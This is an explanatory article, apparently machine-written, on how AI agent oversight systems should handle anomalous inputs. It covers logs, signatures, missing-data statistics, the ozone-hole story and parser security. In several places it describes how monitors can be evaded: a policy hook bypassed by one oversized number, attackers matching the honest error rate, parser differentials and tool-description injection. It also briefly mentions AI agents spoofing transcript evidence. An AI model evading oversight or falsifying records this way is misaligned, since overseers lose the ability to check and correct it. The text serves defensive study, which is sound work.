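# Keeping or rejecting anomalous inputs in AI oversight systems

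## What happens to data that an AI oversight system cannot validate?

An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that acts by calling tools such as databases, e-mail or a command line. Organisations that run agents use an oversight system, which consists of the software and people that record, check, allow, block and review what the agents do. The system checks messages, requests and log entries before relying on them. A check may fail because a message is garbled, a signature does not match, or an entry is missing from a log. Anomalous input is any data that fails a check of format, authenticity or order, or that passes these checks but is unusual.

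Much software discards anomalous input and continues running. This keeps the system from acting on bad data, but it can also erase the only trace of tampering, because people who interfere with an agent or its records may leave anomalous data behind.

### The path of one tool call

A tool call is an agent's request to use a tool with specific arguments. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol for messages between agents that carry evidence for their own claims. In one example, a shop runs one agent for customer service and another for payments. The customer-service agent sends the payments agent a signed message asking it to refund 120 dollars on order 81, for which a person named Alice has approved refunds of up to 200 dollars.

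The payments agent turns the message into a call to the refund tool. Before the call reaches the tool, an enforcement point intercepts it and sends a description of it to the policy decision point, the service that decides whether a tool call may run. The enforcement point can be a wrapper inside the agent's own program or a gateway on the network. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, divides the work the same way, with one component computing the decision from the applicable policies and another enforcing it.

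*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes the next steps in Oathpost, an oversight product that Shaw built. The policy decision point reads counters of recent calls, looks up the tool in a registry, and evaluates the organisation's rules with two separate engines that must agree. It then checks for a kill switch (a flag an operator sets to stop an agent or tool at once), any human approval the call needs, and remaining budget. The decision is to allow the call, deny it, or wait for human approval. The service writes this decision to the log before it answers the agent.

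The log is a hash chain, a series of records in which each stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before. If eᵢ is the record at position i, its fingerprint is

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where SHA-256 is a standard function that reduces any data to a short value of fixed length, and ‖ means joining end to end. Anyone who later edits the refund from 120 dollars to 12 changes its fingerprint, and the fingerprints after it stop matching.

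If the answer is allow, the refund tool runs, and its result needs a separate record because an approved refund may still not be paid. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the tool, which distinguishes four outcomes: the tool finished, the tool ran and reported an error, the tool's server refused the call before running it, or the server crashed partway. The proxy marks a crashed call as executed but unsuccessful. This is the cautious choice for a refund, since the money may have moved before the crash.

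This traffic goes to a monitor, the part of the oversight system that judges whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), monitors can flag, sanitise or block a message, or escalate it to a human. A human reviewer may therefore learn of the refund from an alert after it has happened. The reviewer may also see it beforehand if the policy check returns "review", a third outcome that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds for actions that are lawful but consequential.

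Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) treat the agent as untrusted in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF. In their design, the user's software, the agent and the tool each produce records, so that an auditor can compare one party's account with another's.

The payments agent then receives a second message requesting a refund of 180 dollars on order 82. The message lists the customer-service agent as sender, but its signature is invalid.

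A signature here is a short value that the sender computes from the message with a secret key. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme for tool calls that computes the signature from the session, the tool and a fingerprint of the arguments, so a change to any of them makes the check fail. The failed check on order 82 shows that the message and signature do not match under the recipient's key, but it does not show the cause.

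### Four kinds of anomalous input

Malformed input breaks the expected format. For tool calls, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists missing parameters, wrong types and nonexistent tools. Such input is often a language model's mistake rather than an attack. Small models often produce invalid calls, according to *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026). *AGNT2* (2026), a design for a network on which agents sell services to each other, classes malformed output as a validation failure, not as hostile conduct. The network retries up to twice, then records a parse failure and withholds payment. But an attacker can also craft odd input so that two programs parse it differently. Ghosh gives the example of the network address 0127.0.0.1, which some software parses as 87.0.0.1 and other software as 127.0.0.1. In an earlier draft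 of the protocol, a sender could exploit this difference to fake proof that it had contacted an address.

The order 82 message is unauthenticated input because its signature is missing or does not verify. This too can have ordinary, innocent causes. Web traffic passes through intermediaries, and *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny) notes that the web's rules permit and sometimes require them to transform messages. The standard tolerates harmless changes such as reordered header fields, but a proxy that parses a signed field and writes it out again can still invalidate the signature. Software closer to the agent also alters data. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell commands from real working sessions. Among commands that carried code, escape sequences or long text, the Bash tool of the coding agent Claude Code changed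 12.0% before execution. A signature over the original text would not match any of the changed commands. The hostile explanation is that someone without the key forged the message, or that someone raised the amount in transit.

Out-of-sequence input is missing, repeated or late. A crash can leave a gap in a log, and a slow network can produce duplicates. During Shaw's crash tests of Oathpost, the decision point sometimes answered so slowly that the client software gave up waiting, and 65 calls got two records, one from each. Attacks can look much the same. An intruder may delete a log entry, or capture the valid message about order 81 and send it again to collect a second 120 dollars. The repeated message has a valid signature, so Ghosh's protocol also gives each message a number that the recipient accepts only once, and by default refuses messages more than 300 seconds old. Missing data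 is the hardest to notice because there is nothing to inspect. Kühlewind and Birkholz provide a way for a system to record that data is missing.

Some input is well formed but unusual. For example, the payments agent normally issues five refunds an hour but today issues forty, each with a valid signature. The cause could be a product recall or an attacker who controls the customer-service agent, and no yes-or-no test can tell which. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on tool-using agents, recommends that monitors learn each deployment's usual mix of tools, call rates and arguments, and raise an alert when activity differs from it. These alerts indicate how suspicious the activity is, but someone still has to judge whether it is legitimate.

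### How an agent comes to work against its operator

A subverted agent works against its operator because of injected instructions, altered software, stolen credentials or its own goals. Injection needs the least access, because the agent only has to read a web page or e-mail containing commands that the language model then follows.

A tool that passed inspection can become harmful if its software is later altered. *MCP-38* (2026) catalogues threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In one example, a security team audits and approves a tool server. Weeks later, an attacker replaces the description of the server's file-reading tool with one containing instructions for agents to send secrets out. The protocol gives the agent's software no built-in way to detect the change.

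Another program can use a stolen credential to send messages in the agent's name, possibly without affecting the agent itself. An agent may also pursue aims its operator never gave it, with no outsider involved. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites the break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent investigation of that incident described unsanctioned communication between agents and attempts to spoof or alter transcript evidence.

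These routes leave different evidence. An injected instruction would not by itself explain the bad signature on order 82, because the customer-service agent would sign the fraudulent request with its real key. Ghosh writes that a lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie". The bad signature suggests someone without the key, a change in transit, or a fault. This narrows an investigator's search considerably, if the message still exists.

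### Accept, repair, reject or keep

An oversight system can do five things with an anomalous input.

| Disposition | What happens to the order 82 request | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | It goes forward as if the signature were valid | An ordinary record, with no sign of the failed check unless the software adds one |
| Repair | Software corrects it and checks it again | The corrected version, and the original only if the software saves it |
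| Silent rejection | No refund | Nothing |
| Recorded rejection | No refund | A log entry that it arrived, and why the system refused it |
| Quarantine | No refund | The whole message, isolated from working systems for later examination |

Software can repair some formatting errors, such as by renaming an argument that a model calls "expression" when the tool expects "math_expression". In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), combining this kind of rewriting with better prompts raised scores on a benchmark of tool-call correctness by 14.2 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for better prompts alone. An invalid signature can't be repaired this way. The recipient does not know which part of the message changed, and a new signature from the recipient would not authenticate the sender, so the sender has to send the message again.

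Silent rejection means discarding an input and keeping no trace of it. The 1989 requirements for internet hosts, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, use the similar phrase "silently discard" in a weaker sense. There it means dropping a packet without processing it further or sending an error message to the sender, but the host should still be able to log the error, including the packet's contents.

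*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* prescribes recording every policy decision, whether or not the action proceeds. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes standard reason codes for denials, including detected replays, stale timestamps and sequence violations. Recording only one reason can leave out other faults. Ghosh's verifier checks the format first, then the signature, and stops if the signature is bad. The order 82 message would fail on its signature, and nobody would learn whether it was also a repeat. Oathpost's decision point, by contrast, evaluates every rule and reports all the results.

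In this section, "quarantine" means isolating an input, though many authors use the word for isolating an agent. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a monitor that detects a possible injection marks the agent as under review, and a coordinator weighs this against other alerts before quarantining or clearing the agent. The alert includes a short reason code but never the suspect content, so an operator could quarantine the payments agent and still lose the message that raised suspicion.

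### When the check itself breaks

These dispositions assume that the check works. If the policy decision point crashes, the log runs out of storage, or the monitor stops responding, the system has no verdict on an input that may be sound. A fail-closed system refuses an action that it cannot check or record, while a fail-open system lets the action proceed. A fail-safe system moves to whichever state does the least harm, which may be neither stopping nor continuing.

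A system that fails open can still leave a trace. When Oathpost's client software fails open, it saves a gap marker to disk before the call proceeds, recording that the action ran without the normal check or record. Shaw notes that fail-open is the product's default, even for agents whose policy is otherwise enforced. Whether this default is wise depends on what the agent can do and what would be lost by stopping it.

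*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes a defect in the same product that affected both whether calls were blocked and whether decisions were recorded. Shaw sent identical tool calls through four enforcement points that share one policy. The policy capped a search tool at 100 results, and one call asked for 10³⁰. Three of the enforcement points passed the call to the policy decision point, which denied it and logged the denial. The fourth, a hook inside a coding agent, could not process integers of 2⁵³ or more, so it treated the number as an oversized input and never contacted the decision point. In fail-closed sessions the hook refused the call, but there was no record of a decision. In fail-open sessions it did not stop the call, so an agent could get past the policy by writing one large number. The only trace was an increase in a counter of evidence gaps.

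The hook treated an anomalous input as if the check were unavailable, so a setting meant for outages determined both whether the call could run and what evidence it left. This combined three decisions that can be made separately: whether to act on an input, whether to record it, and what to do when the monitor or the log fails. For example, the shop can refuse the refund on order 82, keep the message, and let the payments agent continue with other orders. If the log then runs out of space, the shop still has to decide whether the agent may continue without a record.

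## What does a monitor lose when bad input is thrown away?

If the shop deletes the message about order 82, its records for the customer-service agent contain only messages with valid signatures. The same is true of every other agent behind the filter, honest or subverted. Honest and subverted agents may differ most in the anomalous data, so discarding it makes them look more alike than they are. This is a form of selection bias, an error that occurs when the content of data affects whether it enters the record.

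The bias also affects what a monitor learns about ordinary behaviour. A monitor that learns from filtered records sees an error rate of zero for honest agents, so if it later receives unfiltered data, it has no basis for judging whether two malformed messages in a hundred is unusual.

### Missing not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by the reason it is missing, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) gives a modern version of the definitions. Let Y be the complete data and M the pattern of gaps in it. Data is missing completely at random if the complete data has no effect on the pattern of gaps:

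P(M = m | Y = y) = P(M = m | Y = y′) for all m, y and y′

A disk fault that wipes one message in a hundred by chance leaves data missing completely at random. Data is missing at random, a weaker condition, if the gaps depend only on things the analyst can still see. For example, a log may lose more messages at busy hours but still show the hour of each loss. Data is missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, as when a filter discards messages because their signatures are bad.

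The difference determines whether an analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes missing at random, in Rubin's sense, as the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore that cause and still draw correct conclusions. Before 1976, analysts commonly assumed that gaps arose purely by chance. Rubin recommended that they model the process that produced the gaps. To do that, the shop needs to know what its filter rejects and how often.

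*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) points out that Rubin's definition concerns only the gaps that actually occurred, so a data set with no gaps always meets it, although several later authors used a stricter version. If the shop's filter rejected nothing last month, that month's record is unbiased. But if the filter rejects inputs silently, the shop cannot tell whether it rejected any. A survey analyst can at least see a blank where an answer should be, but silent rejection removes the blank as well, which statisticians call truncation.

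Information theory has a general rule about filtering, the data processing inequality. Let S be whether the agent is subverted, X all the messages that arrived, and Y what the filter keeps. Because the filter computes Y from X alone,

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; X)

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who has X can run the filter and obtain Y, so Y cannot contain anything about S that X lacks. The filter loses nothing only if what it drops has no further bearing on S.

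The rule depends on the reader being able to use all the data. A human reviewer with an hour may well do better with a short list than with a million raw messages. The shop can give the reviewer that list without deleting the originals, though storing them costs money.

### How much evidence one malformed message provides

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 agent in 1,000 is subverted. Honest agents send malformed messages 0.5% of the time and subverted agents 2% of the time, perhaps because attackers try out inputs that tools might misread.

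The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the agent is subverted, divided by its probability if the agent is honest. For a malformed message this is 2% / 0.5% = 4. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the agent is subverted:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

After one malformed message, the odds that the sender is subverted rise from 1:999 to 4:999, a probability of about 0.4%. The probability stays low because subverted agents are rare. If 100,000 agents each send one message, the 100 subverted agents send about 2 malformed messages and the 99,900 honest agents send about 500.

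Stronger suspicion requires more messages. Each malformed message multiplies the odds by 4, and each well-formed message multiplies them by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions. When the agent is subverted, the average gain per message is

0.02 × ln 4 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.995) ≈ 0.0128

The monitor needs a total gain of ln 999, or about 6.91, to get from 1 in 1,000 to even odds, which takes about 540 messages on average. About half of the agents that reach even odds will be honest, so reaching that point is still not proof.

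The contents of rejected messages can speed this up. A revoked key is a signing key that the shop has cancelled, for example after a theft. Suppose that 0.01% of honest agents' messages are signed with a revoked key, because an agent occasionally misses a key change, and that 1% of subverted agents' messages are. These messages are included in the 0.5% and 2% totals. A message signed with a revoked key then has a likelihood ratio of 100, so a single one raises the probability of subversion to about 9%. The remaining malformed messages have a likelihood ratio of about 2.

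| What the shop keeps about rejected messages | Average gain per message from a subverted agent | Messages needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Never reached |
| A count | 0.0128 | About 540 |
| The contents, including which key signed them | 0.0383 | About 180 |

The shop gets the benefit in the last row only if it keeps enough of each message to test its signature against old keys. If it logged only "invalid signature", it could count the order 82 message but couldn't tell whether the cause was a revoked key or a garbled transmission.

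If malformed messages are rejected silently and not counted, the monitor receives only well-formed messages from every agent. If a subverted agent's well-formed messages look the same as any other agent's, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of subversion stays at 0.1% however many arrive. Numbering the messages would let the monitor count rejections, because each one would leave a gap in the sequence.

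Discarding bad input can also push a monitor's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose its designers forget to account for the filter, so the monitor treats every well-formed message as slight evidence of honesty. If a subverted agent sends 540 messages and about 529 pass the filter, the monitor multiplies the odds of subversion by 0.985 for each one that passes and ends up estimating the chance of subversion at about 1 in 3 million. The error comes from ignoring why messages are missing when Rubin's condition does not hold.

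The calculation also treats messages as independent, but a single software bug can easily produce five malformed messages in a row. Under the independence assumption, those five multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, which takes an agent just past even odds.

### How often ordinary agents fail checks

*AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes malformed tool calls caused by a fault in the tool parser at OpenRouter, a third-party service for accessing models. In 20 of 21 reviews of the model Kimi K2.6, the reviewer reported at least one tool call whose arguments did not parse. In 17 of them, the arguments were wrapped in an unnecessary extra layer. In 15, the agent kept sending nearly identical malformed calls even after error messages had named the missing fields. A simple error counter would have flagged almost all of these runs, but the contents of the rejected calls show one repeated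 fault. Keeping those contents can therefore clear an honest agent as well as expose a subverted one.

Some measured error rates are far higher than the 0.5% in the example. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on different arrangements of the same tools. In one that merged the original tools, the system rejected 66% of the calls made by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, usually because the model had used a tool's original name. Many of the rejected calls were sound requests. When the researchers executed invalid calls as the original actions they referred to, the success rate of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B rose by 69 percentage points.

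The rate of malformed calls also depends on what the developer tells the model. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave models each tool's name and description but not its parameters. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, made at least one invalid call in 79 of 175 runs. Errors included writing "duration" where the tool expected "duration_minutes". When Gurram added the parameter descriptions, malformed calls largely disappeared.

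Tools also return errors for valid calls, such as when an order does not exist. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports tool-error rates of 44% on airline tasks and 72% on retail tasks for agents built on Llama 3.1, another older model.

When honest agents often fail checks, detecting subversion by counting failures takes many more messages. If honest agents failed 44% of the time and subverted agents 45.5%, the same gap of 1.5 percentage points as in the example, reaching even odds would take about 15,000 messages instead of 540. Fixing tool descriptions reduces honest errors, so it also makes the remaining errors more informative.

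Errors have also been weak predictors of ordinary failure. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped an agent at its second error, or when its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. In a comparison run without the monitor, GPT-4o-mini got 100 of the 186 stopped tasks wrong, as scored by checking the tool calls and the values they returned. Stopping the same number of tasks at random would have caught about 130 failures. The error rule alone had looked useful under an earlier, cruder score based on text matching. By that score, the model got 85% of the tasks stopped by the rule wrong, against 56% of all tasks. On three open models, the whole monitor did no better than random stopping even under the text-matching score.

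Naagarajan and Streif found that tool errors were a modest signal of failure. Across 165 runs, they gave an AUROC of 0.684, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.563 to 0.805. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. A detector that read the model's internal activity reached 0.787 on a larger set of runs.

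Even the better detector's alerts are mostly false when failures are rare. When Naagarajan and Streif set it to wrongly flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alerts were correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% were correct if 1% of runs failed. By the same calculation, only about 0.6% would be correct if 1 in 1,000 runs failed. They recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review and keeping its alerts in the audit trail, so that nobody can remove them unnoticed.

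Both studies measured failed tasks, which are different from subversion. A subverted agent may complete its assigned task while leaking data. The 2% error rate for subverted agents in the worked example is an assumption, and a real deployment would need its own estimate.

### When the attacker matches the honest error rate

Counting malformed messages cannot detect an attacker who matches the honest error rate. If the subverted agent sends malformed messages 0.5% of the time, as an honest agent does, both likelihood ratios equal 1 and the count provides no evidence, however long the monitor watches.

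Gurram's experiments show how harmful data can go through without raising the error rate. In one test, the experimenter intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In a replay of 374 altered runs, the error rule fired on 3.2%, compared with 3.5% for the same tasks without the change. The altered call ran normally, so it added no error for the rule to count.

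The stored contents of rejected messages can still help if the attacker matches the total number of errors but not their causes. For example, half of a subverted agent's malformed messages might carry revoked keys, compared with one in fifty for honest agents. But messages that result from injected instructions carry the agent's genuine signature, so the rejected messages may contain no evidence of the attack. The monitor then has to examine the requests in the accepted messages.

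Having to match the honest rate of malformed messages limits an attacker. At 0.5%, an attacker who needs twenty failed attempts to find an input that a tool misreads must spread them over 4,000 messages. If the shop discards malformed messages without counting them, the attacker can fail as often as necessary.

### Did software delete the ozone hole?

The best-known story about discarded anomalies comes from atmospheric science. In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in springtime ozone above the Halley research station in Antarctica. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. According to the popular story, NASA's software had thrown out the low readings as errors, and the agency found them only after the British paper appeared. The Lawrence Hall of Science teaching text *OZ6. The Loss of ’84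 and the Surprise of ’85* repeats a version in which the scientists set the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

Richard McPeters, then head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team, gave a different account in a letter printed in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). He wrote that the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, as possible errors rather than simply throwing them out. Before 1983 nobody had reliably measured a value that low. The satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, some of which were bound to be faulty. In mid-1984 the team processed the data from October 1983 and noticed a sudden increase in flags.

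Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain the technical reason for the flags. The software estimated ozone using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably process readings far outside this range, and they acknowledge that this led to a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica. The team then extended the profiles downwards and calculated ozone values for the rejected readings, which was possible only because it still had the original measurements.

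The delay came mainly from a faulty comparison. The team checked its results against the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 Dobson units when the satellite showed less than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its staff had taken them at the wrong wavelengths. New data from the station in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague, five months before the British paper appeared. Pawan Bhartia told Hansen (*Discovering the ozone hole*, 2012) that by then the team was highly confident the effect was real. The NASA branch responsible for the instrument denies on its website that computers automatically rejected the data.

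Farman's account was less favourable to NASA. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he said that the software had flagged about 70% of one October's data without anyone being told, though NASA had at least not deleted it. Farman was describing another organisation's work second-hand, and the conference summary from December 1984 supports the NASA account. Schmidt, who had often told the popular story himself, concluded that poor communication between research groups was the larger problem. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites confirmed the low readings at Halley, but the letter went to a different NASA centre, and the satellite team had not yet processed that month's data.

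The popular claim is therefore wrong about deletion and about when NASA noticed, but right that a range check kept the low readings out of the routine results. NASA had both a count of the rejected readings and their contents. The jump in the count alerted the team, and the contents allowed it to recover the ozone values. The British team did delete some data. Shanklin told Norton in *Jon Shanklin* (1999) that he corrected readings when he could identify the observer's mistake, such as writing down local time instead of universal time, and removed those he could not explain.

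Keeping rejected data does not ensure that anyone will understand it. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls working on the NASA ozone team in 1978, when it was reprocessing measurements from 1970 and 1971. Kleespies plotted where the software had failed to produce a value and found that the failures clustered over the Antarctic. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving it. Kleespies regards the cluster as an early sign of ozone destruction, but this is uncertain. Bhartia and McPeters note that satellites had recorded values near 200 Dobson units over Antarctica since 1970, so a low reading was not surprising in itself. The surprise in 1985 was the year-to-year decline, which the British team could see because its records went back to the 1950s.

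## Why do security systems reject bad input?

NASA's software flagged ozone readings it could not process reliably, and bad readings usually came from faulty measurements. Security software also receives data from people who want it to fail. An attacker can design a message that makes the software crash, run a hidden command or approve something it should refuse. Many security engineers therefore want software to reject any message it cannot fully validate, which is nearly the opposite of what the engineers of the early internet advised.

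### Postel's advice and its critics

In January 1980 Jon Postel, who edited many early internet standards, published a specification of the Internet Protocol. He acknowledged that programmers might interpret the text in different ways, and advised them to make their software conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. This advice is known as the robustness principle, or Postel's law. According to *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (Allman, 2011), its purpose was to let separately written programs work together.

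Thomson and Schinazi (2023) criticise the principle in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), written on behalf of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of internet standards. They accept that tolerance helped the young internet, when engineers needed working software more than perfect specifications, but they object to its later effects. If one program sends slightly wrong messages and every other program accepts them, its developers never learn of the mistake. Other developers then have to support it, and eventually it becomes part of the standard in practice.

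Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance", treating unspecified conditions as fatal errors so that someone notices and fixes them. They say this works only where people can update the software. The board approved the advice broadly but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that it applied everywhere. The advice suits the shop better than the internet at large, since the shop can change the software around both of its agents.

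These critics of tolerance also oppose discarding bad input silently. Under a 1996 version of the robustness principle, programmers in doubt were supposed to "discard faulty input silently, without returning an error message". Thomson and Schinazi write that ignoring faulty or ambiguous input is almost always the wrong solution, because hidden faults are hard to find.

### Recognising input before acting on it

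Proponents of language-theoretic security argue for rejecting invalid input on security grounds. They treat the set of all valid messages as a formal language, meaning a precisely defined set of strings. Code called a recogniser decides whether a message belongs to the set, and no other code may use the message until the recogniser has finished.

Much software instead checks its input while processing it. Bratus and Patterson (2012), in *Shotgun parsers in the cross-hairs*, call such code a "shotgun parser". Suppose the payments agent's software looks up an order, reserves the money, and only then finds that the currency field is invalid. It has already acted on an invalid message, and an attacker who can choose where to put the error can control how much the software does before finding it.

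How hard recognition is depends on the language. Computer scientists sort formal languages into classes by the computing power that a recogniser needs.

| Class of language | Example | What a recogniser needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Order numbers of exactly eight digits | A fixed amount of memory |
| Deterministic context-free | Correctly matched brackets, nested to any depth | A stack, and one pass from left to right |
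| Context-sensitive | Any text followed by an exact copy of itself | Memory in proportion to the message, and sometimes impractical amounts of time |
| Unrestricted | Computer programs that eventually stop | No recogniser can decide every case |

If the question is undecidable, as in the last row, every possible recogniser will give a wrong answer or no answer for some inputs, so testing cannot fix an overly complex format. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) therefore recommend that designers keep message formats in the first two classes, and they would amend Postel's advice to "Be definite about what you accept."

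An early specification told software not to object to "technical errors where the meaning is still clear". Software cannot judge whether the meaning is clear from the damaged message alone, because that depends on which valid messages it could originally have been. A message requesting a 12-dollar refund looks clear, but it could be a request for 120 dollars that lost its last digit.

A message with a valid signature still needs this check. Sassaman and colleagues write that authentication cannot replace recognition, and they agree with Allman that software should check even the results it gets from cooperating services. The shop's payments agent should therefore fully check messages from the customer-service agent, which could have followed an injected instruction and signed the result with its real key.

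*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) applies the approach to messages between agents. CBCL is a language with eight basic message types, such as "ask" and "tell". Agents can define new types while running, but only within limits that keep the language deterministic context-free. O'Connor used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the parser accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows. O'Connor also proved that every input produces either a valid message or an error of a defined type. Such an error contains the reason for the refusal, which a record of the rejection needs to include.

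The guarantee covers only the parser and the code that expands new message types. A valid CBCL message can contain a quoted instruction to leak the customer database. O'Connor notes that no procedure can decide in general whether a natural-language message will cause harm. Recognition therefore protects the software around a language model much better than it protects the model.

### When two parsers disagree

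Two programs can parse the same message without error and still get different results. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) formally describes a technique for exploiting such differences, the "parse tree differential attack". If the shop's policy decision point read a refund as 20 dollars and the payment tool read it as 200, the shop would pay 200 dollars after approving only 20.

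Programs that interpret the same input differently have given attackers openings for decades. The security engineer Ben Laurie, quoted in meyerweb's *Posts from June 2005* (2005), blamed liberal acceptance of input for a flaw in which web programs handled the same malformed request slightly differently. In the database CouchDB, two parsers resolved a repeated field differently, and users could exploit this to make themselves administrators.

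Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, found that 43 of 55 pairs of parsers used in agent software disagreed on at least one crafted test input, though ordinary inputs caused no disagreement. In their demonstrations, the log kept only the version the checker had approved. Parsing each call once, and passing the checked result to the tool instead of the original text, prevented the tool from interpreting the call differently from the checker.

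Rejecting ambiguous messages prevents many cases in which the checker and the tool interpret the same message differently, and this is probably the strongest argument for strictness in agent systems. But a reviewer who has only the checker's version cannot tell that the tool received a different one. To expose the disagreement, the log must also include either what the tool received or the original message, so that someone can parse it again.

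### Why some systems refuse without replying

An attacker can learn from error messages that show why an input failed, as in the classic padding-oracle attack on encrypted messages.

Many older systems encrypt data in blocks of 16 bytes and fill up the last block with padding. In a common scheme, one byte of padding has the value 1, two bytes both have the value 2, and so on. In a widely used mode called cipher block chaining, the receiver recovers each block of the original text, Pᵢ, from the encrypted blocks Cᵢ and Cᵢ₋₁:

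Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

Here D is decryption with the secret key, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, giving 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. An attacker who has captured the message can predictably change Pᵢ by changing Cᵢ₋₁, without knowing the key.

The attacker sends the server Cᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ as the end of a message, trying different values for the last byte of Cᵢ₋₁. Most attempts produce invalid padding. Suppose the server reports "bad padding" for these, but reports a different error when the padding happens to be valid and a later check fails. The different error tells the attacker that the last decrypted byte is now almost certainly 1. If c was the original last byte of Cᵢ₋₁ and c′ is the value that worked, the secret byte is

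p = 1 ⊕ c′ ⊕ c

For example, if c is 7 and c′ is 66, then p is 68, the code for the letter D. Each byte takes at most 256 attempts, so a block takes at most about 4,100. The server is called an "oracle" because its responses reveal information about the secret text. One defence is to give the same response to every failure, in the same amount of time. Another is to end the connection, so that the attacker cannot continue with the same key.

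Ending the connection after an invalid message creates a different problem when anyone can forge one, because an outsider could break any connection by sending a single bad packet. DTLS faces this risk. It is a protocol that encrypts datagrams, packets that travel independently and may arrive out of order or not at all, and it often runs over UDP, a basic way of sending packets that makes the sender's address easy to fake. The RFC Editor's *The Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Protocol Version 1.3* therefore recommends that software silently discard invalid records, as DTLS calls its units of data, and continue. Software that sends an alert instead must also end the connection, so that attackers cannot keep probing its responses to different errors. An earlier version of the standard, quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2014), explains that DTLS can drop a single record because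 its records are independent of each other, unlike those of the related protocol TLS.

Even when software discards a duplicate record silently, the time it takes could reveal the record's number, which is supposed to be secret. To prevent this, the DTLS 1.3 standard recommends that software decrypt a record before checking whether it is a duplicate.

Replies can also harm third parties. Thomson and Schinazi point out that a server with no record of its connections might have to discard bad messages from unauthenticated senders silently. If it answered each one, an attacker could send it thousands of messages with a victim's address as the sender, and the server would flood the victim with errors.

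Cutting off the sender can be excessive even when nobody has forged anything. Networks use the BGP protocol to tell each other which routes they offer, and they often pass on details from other networks without checking them. An early BGP standard required a network to reset its session with a neighbour after one invalid update, even if the neighbour had only repeated someone else's mistake. Thomson and Schinazi report that few systems followed this rule. Many treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and a 2015 standard adopted this practice with precise rules for different errors.

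The case for not replying is therefore strongest when the sender is unknown. The shop should not reply to the order 82 message, because the reply might go to a forger. It can ask the customer-service agent over a trusted connection whether the agent sent the request. When an authenticated agent misnames a parameter, an error message helps it correct the call. But a subverted agent could use detailed errors to learn the shop's limits, so the shop might send a short error and write the full reason to a log that the agent cannot read.

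### Repairing input instead of rejecting it

Refusing every ambiguous input would also block a lot of harmless traffic. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, studied repairing ambiguous inputs instead, for monitors that watch a copy of an organisation's network traffic for attacks. An attacker can evade such a monitor by sending traffic that the monitor and the receiving computer interpret differently.

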